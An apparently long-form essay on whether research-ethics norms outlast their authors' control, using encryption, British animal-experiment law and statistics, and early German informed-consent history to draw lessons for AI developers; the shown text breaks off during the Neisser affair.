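# How Well Research-Ethics Norms Survive Technological Change, and What This Implies for AI Developers

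## What it means for a norm to outlast control

Research ethics is the body of rules and expectations about how scientists may treat the people, animals and living material they work on. Doctors and scientists wrote many of those rules themselves, for the techniques of their day. But some techniques later become cheap, some pass to companies or amateurs, and some are used to do things the drafters thought nobody would ever do. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now have a practical reason to ask what happens to the rules after such changes, because they are writing norms for a technology they may not be able to keep to themselves.

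A professional norm is a shared expectation about right conduct among the members of an occupation. It may be written or unwritten, and people who break it meet disapproval or a penalty. Some people hope that such norms will keep guiding conduct even after the profession loses control of a technique. Control means the power to decide who may use the technique, through funding, licences, equipment or scarce skill. This hope can be treated as a hypothesis and tested against history.

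MacAskill and Moorhouse propose something close to this hypothesis in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how to prepare for a period in which AI enormously speeds up research. They point out that countries are settling norms on autonomous weapons now, before anyone has built a drone army, and argue that norms set today could last through that period and beyond. Their evidence is the Outer Space Treaty, which has stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. This is weak evidence about research-ethics norms, because a treaty between states is not a professional norm, and a treaty's text can stay unchanged even if states often disregard it.

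Aidinoff and Kaiser's *We've Been Here Before*, a chapter on historical precedents for governing AI, is much more pessimistic. It concludes that voluntary moratoriums by researchers have rarely if ever been enough, especially once a technology has left the controlled laboratory. In spring 1939, for example, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing results on nuclear fission, but some refused. He then proposed that journals accept the papers, record who made each discovery first, and delay publication until it seemed safe. That plan also failed, partly because nobody could enforce it.

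The episode is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems. Szilard never had control to lose, and the other physicists did not yet share the expectation he wanted them to meet, so this was a failed attempt to start a norm. Aidinoff and Kaiser also ask whether self-restraint was enough to protect the public, which is a higher bar. Most of a profession could follow a norm while the public remained exposed to everyone who did not. The success story people usually contrast with such failures is the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Katja Grace wrote *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to check whether that story is true.

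### Two ways of losing control

A technological discontinuity is a change that makes something possible, cheap or widespread when a norm's authors had assumed it was impossible, costly or rare. Suppose that recording a sleeper's dreams takes a £5 million scanner. A dozen hospitals own one, and nearly everyone who runs them belongs to a Society of Dream Recorders, whose single rule is to get the sleeper's permission the evening before. Then a firm brings out a £50 headband that does the same job. Nobody has repealed the rule or argued against it, but the society wrote it for a dozen hospital scanners.

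Here the technique has spread beyond the people whom the norm binds. Control can also disappear without new technology. If the headband never appeared but the hospitals stopped paying the society's inspectors, the same people would run the same scanners with nobody checking on them.

If inspections lapse, the hypothesis predicts that members will keep asking permission out of habit, conscience or concern for their reputation. This is plausible. Hechter and Opp, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on social norms, observe that people who have taken a moral norm to heart feel guilt or shame when they break it, whether or not anyone finds out. If the headband goes on sale, the hypothesis has to make the harder prediction that buyers who never joined the society will adopt its rule. According to the political scientist Martha Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept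 of Norms*, people feel the pull of a norm because they identify with the group that shares it, and professions pass on their norms largely through training. These buyers have neither the membership nor the training, which is a reason to doubt that they would adopt the rule.

Encryption is a case where a norm weakened as the technology spread. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, describes how the US government made and used encryption products before the 1970s, when hardly anyone else needed them. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which made strong encryption practical in many new applications. The US National Security Agency tried and failed to stop funding for such research. In 1979 it began talking with academics, and the two sides agreed that some security review of cryptography research was legitimate, within limits. Over the next two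 decades, banks, online shops and health care came to depend on encryption, and most of that agreement disappeared. Vermeer also blames the lack of sustained contact between officials and the private sector, which felt shut out of the decisions.

### Norms, codes, laws and moratoriums

Announcing a rule does not make it a norm. Finnemore gives the example of commercial cyber-espionage. American officials spoke out against it for some time, but a norm began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on. Finnemore also separates norms from principles such as "information ought to be free", which leave open who must do what. A norm specifies what particular people should do, so it is harder to agree on but easier to hold someone to.

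A code is a written statement of a profession's norms, usually adopted by an association that can reprimand or expel members but cannot prosecute them. According to Hechter and Opp, legislators create legal norms deliberately, write them down precisely and attach particular sanctions, and a specialised bureaucracy enforces them. Social norms are often unwritten, with unclear boundaries, and people enforce them informally. However, Finnemore notes that many professional norms in computing started as best practice and were later written into statutes, and the same happened to several norms of research ethics. It is then difficult to tell whether people are obeying the norm or the law.

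A moratorium is an agreed or ordered pause on a kind of work, usually until stated conditions are met. Vermeer, following earlier work on genetic engineering, distinguishes it from a ban, which people presume to be permanent. He also sorts moratoriums by whether a legislature, another arm of government, or scientists themselves impose them. A moratorium that ends because researchers have met its conditions has succeeded, so scoring it as an eroded norm would be a mistake.

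### Three measures of durability

Whether a norm has survived depends on which of at least three things one measures. Survival of wording means that the profession or the state still officially affirms the norm's text or central principle. Coverage is the share of the relevant activity to which the norm applies. Observance is how far the people to whom it applies do what it requires.

A group can keep following a norm while its share of the activity shrinks. Suppose the scanners produce 1,000 dream recordings a year, and members of the society make 900 of them, always with permission. After the headband arrives, the members still make 900 a year with permission, but the total rises to 4,500, so their share falls from 90% to 20%.

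| Situation | Recordings a year | Made by members | Of those, with permission | Coverage | Observance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the headband | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 90% | 100% |
| After the headband | 4,500 | 900 | 900 | 20% | 100% |
| No headband, inspections end | 1,000 | 900 | 200 | 90% | 22% |

After the headband, the share of recordings covered by the society's rule has fallen from 90% to 20%, and the number outside it has risen from 100 to 3,600, even though the rule's wording is unchanged and every member still obeys it.

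Multiplying coverage by observance gives the share of all recordings in which the rule applies and is obeyed. That share is 20% both after the headband arrives and after inspections end, so a sleeper might notice no difference between the two situations. But they need very different remedies, since the first requires extending the rule to headband owners and the second requires bringing back the inspectors.

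Political scientists who study norms between states have built measures along similar lines. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) argues that assessing a norm requires looking at both how often people violate it and what they say. It considers a norm stable while people still call a breach a breach and compliance stays comparatively high, and eroding when breaches become widespread and nobody calls them breaches any more. A violation can even strengthen a norm if others condemn it or the violator feels obliged to claim a special exception. The paper also separates disputes about whether a norm applies to a given situation from disputes about whether it is a good norm. New technology produces many disputes about whether a norm applies, such as whether the society's rule covers a headband worn by someone who is only daydreaming, and how people settle them often determines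 what the norm covers.

*Norms*, an encyclopedia entry by Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026), summarises later work in which Deitelhoff and Zimmermann use four indicators: acceptance of the norm in treaties or debate, third parties' reactions to violations, compliance, and incorporation into institutions. Acceptance and compliance correspond roughly to wording and observance. None of the indicators directly measures the share of an activity that falls under the norm. That omission is reasonable for states, since there are about two hundred of them and new ones seldom appear, but not for a profession like dream recording, which anybody with £50 can enter.

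Coverage is also the hardest of the three to measure. Professional bodies and regulators keep records on the people they supervise, but nobody has to report activity outside their reach. An estimate of coverage therefore usually has a fairly reliable numerator and a guessed denominator. Claims that a norm has lasted often rest on its wording, probably because wording is easy to check.

### Rival explanations

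A norm that scores well on all three measures after its authors have lost control may itself have done very little.

When people hold back from a technology, the cause may be law rather than a norm. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of AI, looked for cases in which people held back despite strong reasons to go ahead. One was the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that such trials could have sped up the deployment of covid vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Yet nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the ordinary way. It is hard to tell how much of this restraint under great pressure came from the medical norm itself, because review boards enforce the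 norm, and AI Impacts thinks medical norms are powerful because they make people stick to regulations. Better evidence of a norm's separate effect would be conduct that went beyond what the law required, came before the law, or fell outside its reach. Even such conduct may come from a mistaken belief about the law. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas on technologies that people delayed or abandoned, gives the example of the mechanised sawmill, which went unpursued in England for centuries because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed it.

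People may also have kept to the norm because it required little sacrifice. It is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by having a vaccine two months sooner, and AI Impacts considers this kind of uncertainty about who stood to gain the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show resistance to temptation. The norm against plastic microbeads, on which Dal Mastio and Panizza cite research, spread rapidly worldwide partly because companies could adapt at low cost. Somebody giving up money, a discovery or a promotion to keep to a norm is good evidence of its strength.

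A third possibility is that the feared harm proved small. If no disaster follows, people may credit the rule with preventing something that was never going to happen. And if the profession relaxes the rule because experience has shown the danger to be slight, a critic may mistake this learning for erosion. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) proposes using the public revision histories of AI companies' safety policies to tell learning from drift. "Normalization of deviance" is the process by which an organisation comes to treat departures from its own standards as normal. If a company is drifting, its procedural language should grow more permissive and its provisions for adjusting to competitors should become firmer. If it is learning, it should qualify or strengthen its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The test is sensible, but "qualify" is vague, and telling learning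 from drift also requires evidence of what the company knew about the danger when it made the change.

Finally, perhaps nobody was able to break the norm. Compliance is not evidence of a norm's strength if breaking it was impossible, so the time a norm has lasted should be counted only from when there is dated evidence, such as a published method or a working device, that somebody could have done the forbidden thing. Maas warns against assuming too readily, in hindsight, that an abandoned technology was never viable. Most of the 31 to 38 or so nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began were abandoned. Sometimes the technology was indeed not viable, but in a few cases, Maas finds, the people involved appear to have stopped because of genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure.

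### Choosing the cases

Six histories from research ethics allow some test of the hypothesis: animal experiments, consent to medical research before 1979, consent in data and online research, recombinant DNA, the 14-day limit on growing human embryos, and heritable gene editing. Each has a norm that can be dated, a later change in what researchers could do or who could do it, and enough records to trace, at least roughly, how the norm was worded, what it covered and how well it was observed.

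Those requirements bias the sample. A norm that a profession quietly dropped within ten years of a new instrument's arrival probably left no code and attracted no anniversary conference or historian, so it is missing from the sample, which makes norms in general look more durable than they are. Maas describes a similar gap in the record of restraint. Only publicly documented cases can be counted, and technologies that people considered and dropped survive as obscure footnotes, so observers underestimate how often restraint has worked. Scandals also lead observers to underestimate compliance, because a violation produces inquiries and newspaper stories, while a thousand researchers who asked permission produce only signed forms. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out, and six cases chosen for their records cannot yield a survival rate.

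Fame also influenced which cases were selected. Vermeer chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from them for AI, and recombinant DNA and gene editing have stayed in the literature because of the same interest. The six cases are also not fully independent. Vermeer finds a similar pattern of governance in the recombinant DNA debate of the 1970s and the gene editing debate four decades later, when scientists again responded to a powerful new technique by calling for a voluntary pause.

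## Animal experiments in Britain, from anaesthesia to genetically altered mice

The oldest of the six norms is that scientists should cause animals no more pain than an experiment needs. British physiologists began writing it down in the 1830s. Two technical changes have tested it since: anaesthesia in the 1840s and the genetic alteration of mice in the late twentieth century. Parliament turned the norm into law in 1876 and again in 1986, so for most of its history it is hard to tell whether scientists followed it out of professional conscience or because the law required it.

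### From Hall's principles to the rules of 1871

Marshall Hall, an English neurophysiologist who experimented on animals himself, proposed in 1831 that physiologists form a society to regulate such work. He also set out five principles for animal experiments. *An Anglocentric History of Anaesthetics and Analgesics in the Refinement of Animal Experiments* (Clutton, 2020) dates them to 1835, although other accounts give 1831. Hall held that scientists should experiment only if observation could not supply the answer, and only with a clear and attainable objective. They should know earlier work well enough to avoid repeating it needlessly. They should cause the least possible suffering, often by using less sentient animals, such as frogs and fish, or animals that had just died. And they should arrange each experiment to give the clearest possible result, so that nobody would need to repeat it.

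Most of this was good scientific practice anyway. A physiologist who read the literature and got clean results would waste less effort as well as fewer animals. The demand to limit suffering was the most likely to restrict research, but Hall could not ask for much, because in the 1830s nobody had a reliable way to stop an animal feeling an operation. Hall's proposed society was never formed. British physiologists founded a society only in 1876, long after his death, to protect their interests while Parliament was preparing to regulate them.

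In 1871 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science proposed four rules for animal experiments, which the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Vivisection* reprints. Scientists should use an anaesthetic in every experiment that allows one. They should not perform painful experiments merely to illustrate a known fact to students. If the search for new knowledge required a painful experiment, a skilled person should do it in a proper laboratory, with adequate instruments and assistants, so that the suffering would not be wasted. Trainee vets should not operate on living animals just to improve their dexterity. The rules set no penalties and made nobody responsible for checking compliance.

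### What ether and chloroform changed

Hall had asked for as little suffering as possible, while the British Association asked for an anaesthetic wherever one could be used. The difference is largely due to the discovery of anaesthetics. In 1664 Robert Hooke opened a dog's chest and kept the animal alive by inflating its lungs. Clutton recounts that Hooke then told Robert Boyle he was very reluctant to repeat the experiment, because of the torture of the creature, unless somebody could find a way to stupefy it. He doubted that opium would work. Nearly two centuries later, in October 1846, William Morton gave a convincing demonstration of ether on a patient in Massachusetts, and James Young Simpson introduced chloroform in Britain the following year. Animal experiments had helped, since Robert Glover had already injected chloroform into dogs and watched them lose consciousness and recover.

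Anaesthesia made each operation on an animal less painful than it would have been in Hooke's day, but it also widened what researchers could do and gave them more reason to operate. An unconscious animal lies still, so a surgeon can carry out long and delicate operations on it. Anaesthesia also reduced the effects of pain on the body, which had troubled experimenters for centuries. William Harvey had complained that the hearts of his conscious animals moved too fast to study. The reluctance that had stopped Hooke was also weaker. By 1881 Gerald Yeo, a London physiologist, could remove parts of monkeys' brains and keep the animals alive afterwards to see which movements and sensations they had lost.

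Anaesthesia also let critics demand more, because experimenters could now prevent pain during surgery. François Magendie, the French physiologist whose public dissections of conscious animals did much to provoke opposition in Britain, had no effective anaesthetic for the first forty years of his career. Clutton points out that this does not excuse his last nine years, when one was available.

The new rule was easy to follow in most experiments, so compliance with it is weak evidence of moral commitment. Emanuel Klein, a leading London experimenter of the 1870s, said that he anaesthetised animals only to protect himself from scratches. Some scientists did have a reason to resist the rule. They argued that anaesthetics disturb the body as much as pain does, and Clutton notes that some still argue this.

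Curare separated the experimenter's convenience from the animal's welfare. It is a plant poison that paralyses the muscles without dulling sensation, so an animal under curare lies as still as an anaesthetised one but can feel everything. George Hoggan, a doctor who had spent four months working with the physiologist Claude Bernard in France, described the laboratory's cruelty in a letter to the *Morning Post* in February 1875, and newspapers reprinted it widely. Hoggan was particularly sceptical about curare, and later called anaesthetics "the greatest curse to vivisectible animals" because he thought that they gave animals no real protection in such a laboratory. (Vivisection is the practice of cutting into living animals for research.)

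### Why the voluntary rules lasted only five years

In 1873 the physiologist John Burdon Sanderson, with Klein and other colleagues, published the *Handbook for the Physiological Laboratory*, a manual of experiments described in its introduction as a book for beginners. Boddice explains in *Darwin's Compromise* (2021) that it contained no general instruction to use anaesthetics or treat animals humanely, and did not tell readers to work under supervision in a proper laboratory. Hamilton writes in *On the Cruelty to Animals Act, 15 August 1876* that it also did not mention the British Association's rules, although they were only two years old.

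Burdon Sanderson later explained that anaesthesia was "a thing taken for granted" among physiologists. This may well have been true, since by his own estimate Britain had only about fifteen experimental physiologists, and a newcomer could pick up the custom by working beside one of them. But a textbook for beginners was meant to train many more, and some of them would learn from the book without ever meeting the people who wrote it. Some new physiologists might therefore not learn the custom, even though the people who had set it still ran the country's laboratories.

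A year later the French physiologist Eugène Magnan injected alcohol and absinthe into dogs at a meeting of the British Medical Association in Norwich, to show that this could cause epilepsy. Doctors in the audience broke up the demonstration. The president of the Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland cut one dog's restraints and called the magistrates. These objections are good evidence of a working norm, because no one had ordered the doctors to object and the rules of 1871 condemned this kind of demonstration. The *British Medical Journal* observed that the effects of alcohol and absinthe on people were already well known. But the doctors could not punish anyone. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA) prosecuted under the existing cruelty law, but the case against the three English organisers failed because they had arranged the demonstration without taking part.

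Frances Power Cobbe, a writer who later led the antivivisection movement, asked what scientists would do in private laboratories if Magnan felt free to do this in front of the press. Outsiders could not check any answer the profession gave.

In May 1875 two rival bills reached Parliament within eight days of each other. Lord Henniker's bill, which Cobbe had commissioned, would have required registered premises, inspection, and anaesthetics unless the experimenter held a special licence. Lyon Playfair's bill, which came from Burdon Sanderson, Charles Darwin and the biologist Thomas Huxley, built on the rules of 1871 and would have required a licence only for painful experiments. Darwin was troubled to hear that some experimenters had not used anaesthetics when they could have, but he also feared that Parliament would pass a law harsh enough to destroy British physiology. Huxley told Darwin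 that a moderate bill was right in itself and would also weaken their opponents.

The scientists stopped supporting their own bill after Playfair amended it. Huxley and others realised that the amended version might accidentally outlaw vivisection in teaching, including their own. Burdon Sanderson withdrew his support, both bills lapsed, and the government appointed a Royal Commission.

The commission's seven members included Huxley and an antivivisectionist editor, Richard Holt Hutton, and they heard 53 witnesses. Nearly all the practising physiologists said that colleagues already used anaesthetics widely, and the commission believed them. Then Klein gave his answer about scratches. Huxley complained that Klein had done more for the physiologists' enemies than those enemies could have done together. Hamilton cites the historian Richard French, who thinks the commission would not have recommended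 regulation without Klein's evidence. If French is right, Parliament acted because Klein, who had co-written the profession's standard manual, had publicly shown that physiologists could not vouch for all their colleagues, and not because most of them were breaking their own rules.

### What Parliament enacted

The *Cruelty to Animals Act* became law on 15 August 1876 and was the first law in the world to regulate experiments on animals. Performing a painful experiment on a living vertebrate without a licence from the Home Secretary became a crime, punishable by a fine of up to £50 for a first offence and by a fine of up to £100 or three months in prison for later offences. Much of the Act's content came from the profession's own earlier standards.

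| Subject | Hall, 1830s | British Association, 1871 | Act of 1876 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | Cause as little as possible | Use an anaesthetic wherever the experiment allows | Use an anaesthetic throughout, unless a certificate states that it would defeat the experiment |
| Known results | Avoid needless repetition | No painful experiments merely to illustrate them | Certificate needed to retest a discovery, or to illustrate a lecture using anaesthetised animals |
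| People and places | No rule | Skilled people in proper laboratories | Licensed people; the Home Secretary may require a registered place |
| Practising surgery | No rule | Not in veterinary training | Not allowed for anyone |
| Species | Prefer less sentient animals | No rule | Extra certificate to use a dog or cat without anaesthetic, or to use a horse, ass or mule at all |

An experimenter also had to kill an anaesthetised animal before it woke if it was seriously injured or likely to be in pain, unless a certificate allowed it to live. The president of a leading scientific or medical body issued certificates, usually together with a professor in a medical subject, and the Home Secretary could cancel them.

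One sentence of the Act stated that curare, a paralysing drug, did not count as an anaesthetic. Without it, an experimenter could have claimed to follow the anaesthesia rule while operating on an animal that was paralysed but still felt pain. According to the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026), researchers may still use muscle-paralysing drugs only with specific authority and with the anaesthesia or pain relief that their licence specifies. Licence holders mentioned such drugs in 13 of their 2,690 returns for 2025, and eight of the 13 reported using them under general anaesthesia.

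Doctors and scientists lobbied intensely and won large concessions before the bill passed. The government's first draft would have banned all experiments on dogs and cats and required every experiment to have a medically useful purpose. The final text allowed experiments on both species and accepted new physiological knowledge as a purpose. It also prevented anyone from prosecuting a licence holder without the Home Secretary's written consent.

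### Who ran the licensing system

In November 1881 Cobbe's society prosecuted the neurologist David Ferrier over the brain-damaged monkeys that delegates to a medical congress had seen in Yeo's laboratory. The case collapsed because Yeo had performed the operations and held a licence for them. The prosecution still alarmed doctors and scientists, who founded the Association for the Advancement of Medicine by Research the following year.

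Boddice found in the association's own records that it quickly became part of the licensing system. By the end of 1882 the Home Secretary had proposed to consider only applications that the association had recommended. Its members did not have to recuse themselves from their own applications. In one case a government inspector reported that a set of proposed experiments on dogs would cause considerable suffering and was unlikely to advance knowledge. The association replied in support of the application, and the Home Secretary granted the licence within a week. The government did not publicly acknowledge the arrangement, and scientists continued to complain that the Act was stifling research. Boddice concludes that the Act was in fact a dead letter. Hamilton reports that the arrangement was still in place in 1913, when a second Royal Commission kept it with small adjustments.

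The notebooks of George Poore and James Russell, two doctors who served as inspectors in the 1890s, suggest that "dead letter" goes too far. Poore told Russell that he was not expected to be a detective, but both men enforced the paperwork. In January 1895 Poore discovered that a researcher named Fenwick had operated on a cat without the right certificates, and the Home Secretary revoked Fenwick's licence. A few months later Charles Sherrington, who later won a Nobel Prize, had to wait an extra month for certificates because he had operated on cats without them. Russell also refused to approve a new animal house at the University of Glasgow, designed by an eminent architect, because of its lighting and low ceiling.

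The inspectors were much less useful on pain, the Act's main concern. Their notes almost always describe the animals as comfortable or lively. In 1894 Russell saw two rabbits whose thyroid glands the physiologist George Murray had removed, and recorded that they were well. Murray later published an account of what was probably one of these rabbits. It became dull, ate less, lost much of the hair on its ears and nose, and finally bled from the womb, at which point Murray killed it. Inspection records can therefore show fairly well whether researchers held the right certificates, but not whether they spared animals pain.

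These records also make the period limited evidence on whether a norm can survive after a profession loses control over who can experiment. The profession lost formal control in 1876 but had recovered much of it in practice by 1883. Its members still decided who got a licence for the next thirty years, so good conduct in those years would not show that the norm could last without their control. The law did solve the problem that the *Handbook* had created, because every newcomer fell under the same rules as the original fifteen or so physiologists, even as the number of licence holders rose from 75 in 1888 to 110 in 1890.

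### The Three Rs

The Act of 1876 set no limit on the number of animals used in experiments. In 1985 campaigners put up a memorial in London with an inscription, quoted by Hamilton, that gives 19,084 animals for 1903 and 3,497,355 for 1984. The campaigners were not neutral, but by their figures the annual number grew about 180-fold under the same law.

In 1959 the zoologist William Russell and the microbiologist Rex Burch published *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique*, which gave the norm its modern form, the Three Rs. Replacement means using something that cannot suffer, such as a cell culture, instead of a conscious animal. Reduction means using fewer animals to get the same amount of information with the same precision. Refinement means making procedures less painful or distressing for the animals that researchers still use. Hall had asked for something like each of these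 more than a century earlier. Russell and Burch called anaesthetics "the greatest single advance in humane technique" (quoted by Clutton) and thought experimental biology could hardly have advanced without them.

Few scientists took much notice of the book for nearly two decades. The 1876 Act did not require them to, and replacing an animal was harder than anaesthetising it, since a researcher may have to spend years developing another method. Interest grew in the late 1970s, particularly after the physiologist David Smyth organised a 1978 book on alternatives to animal experiments around the Three Rs.

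The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 replaced the Victorian law. Before licensing a project, the Home Secretary had to weigh the likely harm to the animals against the likely benefit, and be satisfied that the applicant had properly considered methods that did not use protected animals. The European Union went further in its 2010 directive on animals used in science, which names replacement, reduction and refinement (the Three Rs) as principles and full replacement as the final goal. Britain amended the 1986 Act to implement the directive from January 2013, 54 years after Russell and Burch's book. Each project licence now has a plain-language public summary, which must show how the work will comply with the Three Rs.

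The law's coverage also grew. The 1876 Act excluded all invertebrates, but the current one protects cephalopods, which include octopuses and squid. The current Act applies to any scientific or educational procedure that may hurt a protected animal at least as much as the skilled insertion of a needle.

### What the yearly totals count

The Home Office publishes the number of procedures each year. If researchers inject 40 mice in one study, that counts as 40 procedures, even if each mouse goes through several stages. If they later use one of those mice in a second study, that adds another procedure but no new animal.

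Under the 1986 Act, the annual number of procedures fell from 1987 to 2001, then rose to a peak of about 4.1 million in 2015. It dropped sharply in 2020, when lockdowns closed many laboratories, recovered slightly in 2021, and has fallen every year since. The 2025 total of 2.54 million was the lowest since the Act came in. The Royal Society of Biology's *Statistics of animals used in science released for 2017* (2018) gives figures from partway through the decline after 2015, which can show which kinds of procedure have become less common.

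| Type of procedure | 2017 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 1.89 million | 1.32 million | −30% |
| Creating and breeding genetically altered animals | 1.90 million | 1.22 million | −36% |
| Total | 3.79 million | 2.54 million | −33% |

Once biologists could add or disable chosen genes, they could breed mice with conditions resembling particular human diseases, which made mice useful for questions they could not have helped with before. The law treats breeding such an animal as a procedure in itself, so a genetically altered mouse adds one to the total even if nobody ever experiments on it. Breeding accounted for 1.22 million procedures in 2025, or 48% of the total. Of these, 85% maintained established lines, and 89% involved an animal with an altered gene that did it no apparent harm.

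Much of the rise between 2001 and 2015 probably came from this kind of breeding. The total therefore mixes very different events. In 2025, about 72% of breeding procedures and 17% of experiments turned out to cause less suffering than a needle prick. Together these were about 1.1 million procedures, more than two-fifths of the total.

Officials also changed what they counted. Before 1987 they counted "experiments" under the Victorian law. The 1986 Act introduced the broader term "scientific procedures", which the Home Office says largely explains the increase immediately afterwards. The campaigners' figure for 1984 is therefore not a fair starting point for judging the present Act.

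The other break came in 2014, when the Home Office began counting procedures when they finished rather than when they started, following the EU directive (*User guide to annual statistics of scientific procedures on living animals*, 2025). A procedure that began in 2013 and ended in 2014 should therefore appear in both years. Some licence holders also filed duplicate returns or misclassified severity in the first year. The Home Office considers the totals comparable all the way back because the definition of a procedure did not change, but it warns that some older breakdowns by species, purpose, genetic status and severity are not comparable. The peak came in the second year of the new system, so its exact height is less reliable than the long-term trend.

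The annual figures also leave out many animals. Holder (2018), in *Additional animal research statistics for Great Britain, 2017*, reports that laboratories bred 1,810,091 unaltered animals that died or were killed in 2017 without going through any procedure. Some were breeding stock, and others supplied only tissue. The Royal Society of Biology's *RSB welcomes reporting of number of animals bred for research* puts the full number for that year at 5.53 million, so the annual figures missed about one in three.

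### Whether researchers have observed "reduction"

The reduction principle concerns how many animals researchers use to learn a given amount. The Home Office counts only the animals, so a falling total does not show that researchers have followed the principle.

Suppose a laboratory answers ten questions a year with 100 mice each, then finds a better statistical design that needs only 70 mice per question. This is what Russell and Burch meant by reduction. But if its funders then pay for 15 questions the next year, the laboratory will use 1,050 mice instead of 1,000, and the national total will rise. If another laboratory that uses 1,000 mice a year loses its grant and closes, the total will fall by 1,000, even if nobody there ever considered reduction.

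The Home Office says that the number of procedures depends on the focus of research, the economic climate and worldwide trends in technology. The rise before 2015 and the decline since are therefore both weak evidence of whether researchers followed the principle. Better tests would be the number of animals used in comparable experiments over many years, and the number of projects that inspectors sent back because researchers had asked to use too many animals.

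The figures on refinement have a different weakness. Researchers began reporting the actual severity of each procedure only in 2014, and they took time to learn the categories. Between 2015 and 2017 the share of breeding procedures classed as "mild" fell and the share below the needle threshold rose, but Home Office inspectors think people were labelling the same procedures more accurately. Among experiments, the share that researchers classed as severe fell from 3.4% in 2024 to 1.3% in 2025. This would be an impressive improvement if it came from gentler methods, but a drop that large in a single year could also reflect a different mix of experiments or another change in labelling. It will be stronger evidence of refinement if it lasts.

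### The plans to replace animal tests

Governments have recently put more weight on replacement. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, announced that it would phase out its animal-testing requirement for monoclonal antibodies (laboratory-made antibodies used as drugs) and some other medicines. It wanted companies to use computer models and human cells or miniature organs instead, and hoped to make animal studies the exception within three to five years. In the same month the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, said it would give priority to human-based methods. In December 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance that would let makers of certain antibodies shorten or skip long safety studies in monkeys. These measures change what evidence the FDA asks for and what research the NIH prefers to fund, but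 they don't ban animal experiments.

The British government published a strategy, *Replacing animals in science*, in November 2025. The statistics for that year give an early indication of progress towards its first targets.

| Test | Aim of the strategy | Procedures in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit test for fever-causing contaminants in medicines | Only validated alternatives by the end of 2025 | 0 |
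| Skin irritation, for UK regulators | Only validated alternatives by the end of 2026 | 0 |
| Eye irritation, for UK regulators | Only validated alternatives by the end of 2026 | 0 |
| Skin sensitisation, for UK regulators | Only validated alternatives by the end of 2026 | 31, all for requirements that come from EU law |
| Forced swim test, which puts an animal in water it cannot escape | No more licences for its use as a model of depression | 93, of which 53 used a water maze that tests memory |

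The strategy appeared near the end of a year in which three of these counts were zero, so the government was largely confirming a change that laboratories had already made.

The strategy aims to cut the use of dogs and monkeys in studies of how the body absorbs and clears a drug by at least 35% by 2030. The Home Office intends to publish figures on these studies but had not started by its July 2026 release. Across all experiments, procedures on primates rose by 15% to 2,236 in 2025, and those on dogs rose by 9% to 2,889, even though licence holders have to show that no other species would be suitable. Regulatory tests, mostly to check the safety of medicines and medical devices, accounted for 88% of the primate procedures and 73% of the dog procedures. A company cannot drop a monkey study that a regulator insists on, even if its own scientists would prefer to, so changes in regulators' demands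 may matter more here than any change in professional attitudes.

New methods are making the norm easier to follow in some kinds of testing. Researchers once commonly made monoclonal antibodies by growing them in fluid in the abdomens of live mice. A method without animals now exists, and nobody in Britain reported using the old one in 2025. Ether similarly made it easier to meet an old demand in the 1840s, and critics then asked for more. The law can reinforce the change once a substitute is available. Britain banned animal tests for the consumer safety of cosmetics in 1998, and in 2023 the government also stopped licensing worker and environmental safety tests on animals for chemicals used only in cosmetics. There were no such tests in 2025.

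Animals are harder to replace in basic research, which accounted for about 710,000 experimental procedures in 2025, or 54% of the total. Its largest fields were the nervous system and the immune system. Scientists can answer some questions in these fields with cells in a dish, but they cannot use them to study how a whole animal behaves or how its organs respond to one another over months. A scientist who stops using animals may therefore have to abandon the question. The total number of experimental procedures fell by 8% in 2025, but the figures do not show how much of the fall came from new methods and how much from tighter budgets or a change of subject.

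## Consent to medical experiments in Germany and the United States, 1900 to 1979

From 1876 a British scientist needed a licence to perform a painful experiment on a frog, but no comparable law covered experiments on patients. *The Ethical Governance of German Physicians, 1890-1939* (Dingwall and Rozelle, 2011) gives as one reason that British doctors did little research on people. German doctors did much more, often on poor patients who in effect received care in exchange for letting doctors study them. In 1900, Prussia, the largest German state, issued rules for such research. They included an early version of informed consent, the norm that people should take part in research only if they have agreed freely and know what it involves.

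### The Neisser affair and the Prussian directive of 1900

In 1892 Albert Neisser, a professor in Breslau who had discovered the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea, tested whether serum from syphilis patients could protect other people from syphilis. He injected it without consent into eight or nine women and girls (accounts differ), who thought the injections were ordinary treatment. Four of them, all prostitutes, later developed syphilis. Neisser was convinced that they had caught it through sex, but he conceded in print that he could not rule out the injections as the cause.

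*Die Genese des Informed Consent im Kontext der medizinischen Forschungsethik 1900–1931* (Moll and Krischel, 2023) quotes one of Neisser's assistants, who said the staff never injected anyone who refused. The assistant also assumed Neisser knew very well that the staff would have got nowhere by telling patients the whole truth. So the clinic already recognised a duty to respect refusals, but avoided them by keeping patients ignorant.

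A Munich newspaper took up the case in a series on poor people in hospitals, and the Prussian parliament debated it. Many of Neisser's colleagues saw nothing wrong with what he had done. But the government had asked lawyers for their opinion, and most academic lawyers held that a medical procedure without consent was an assault. In December 1900 a disciplinary court reprimanded Neisser and fined him 300 marks, and he became a full professor seven years later.

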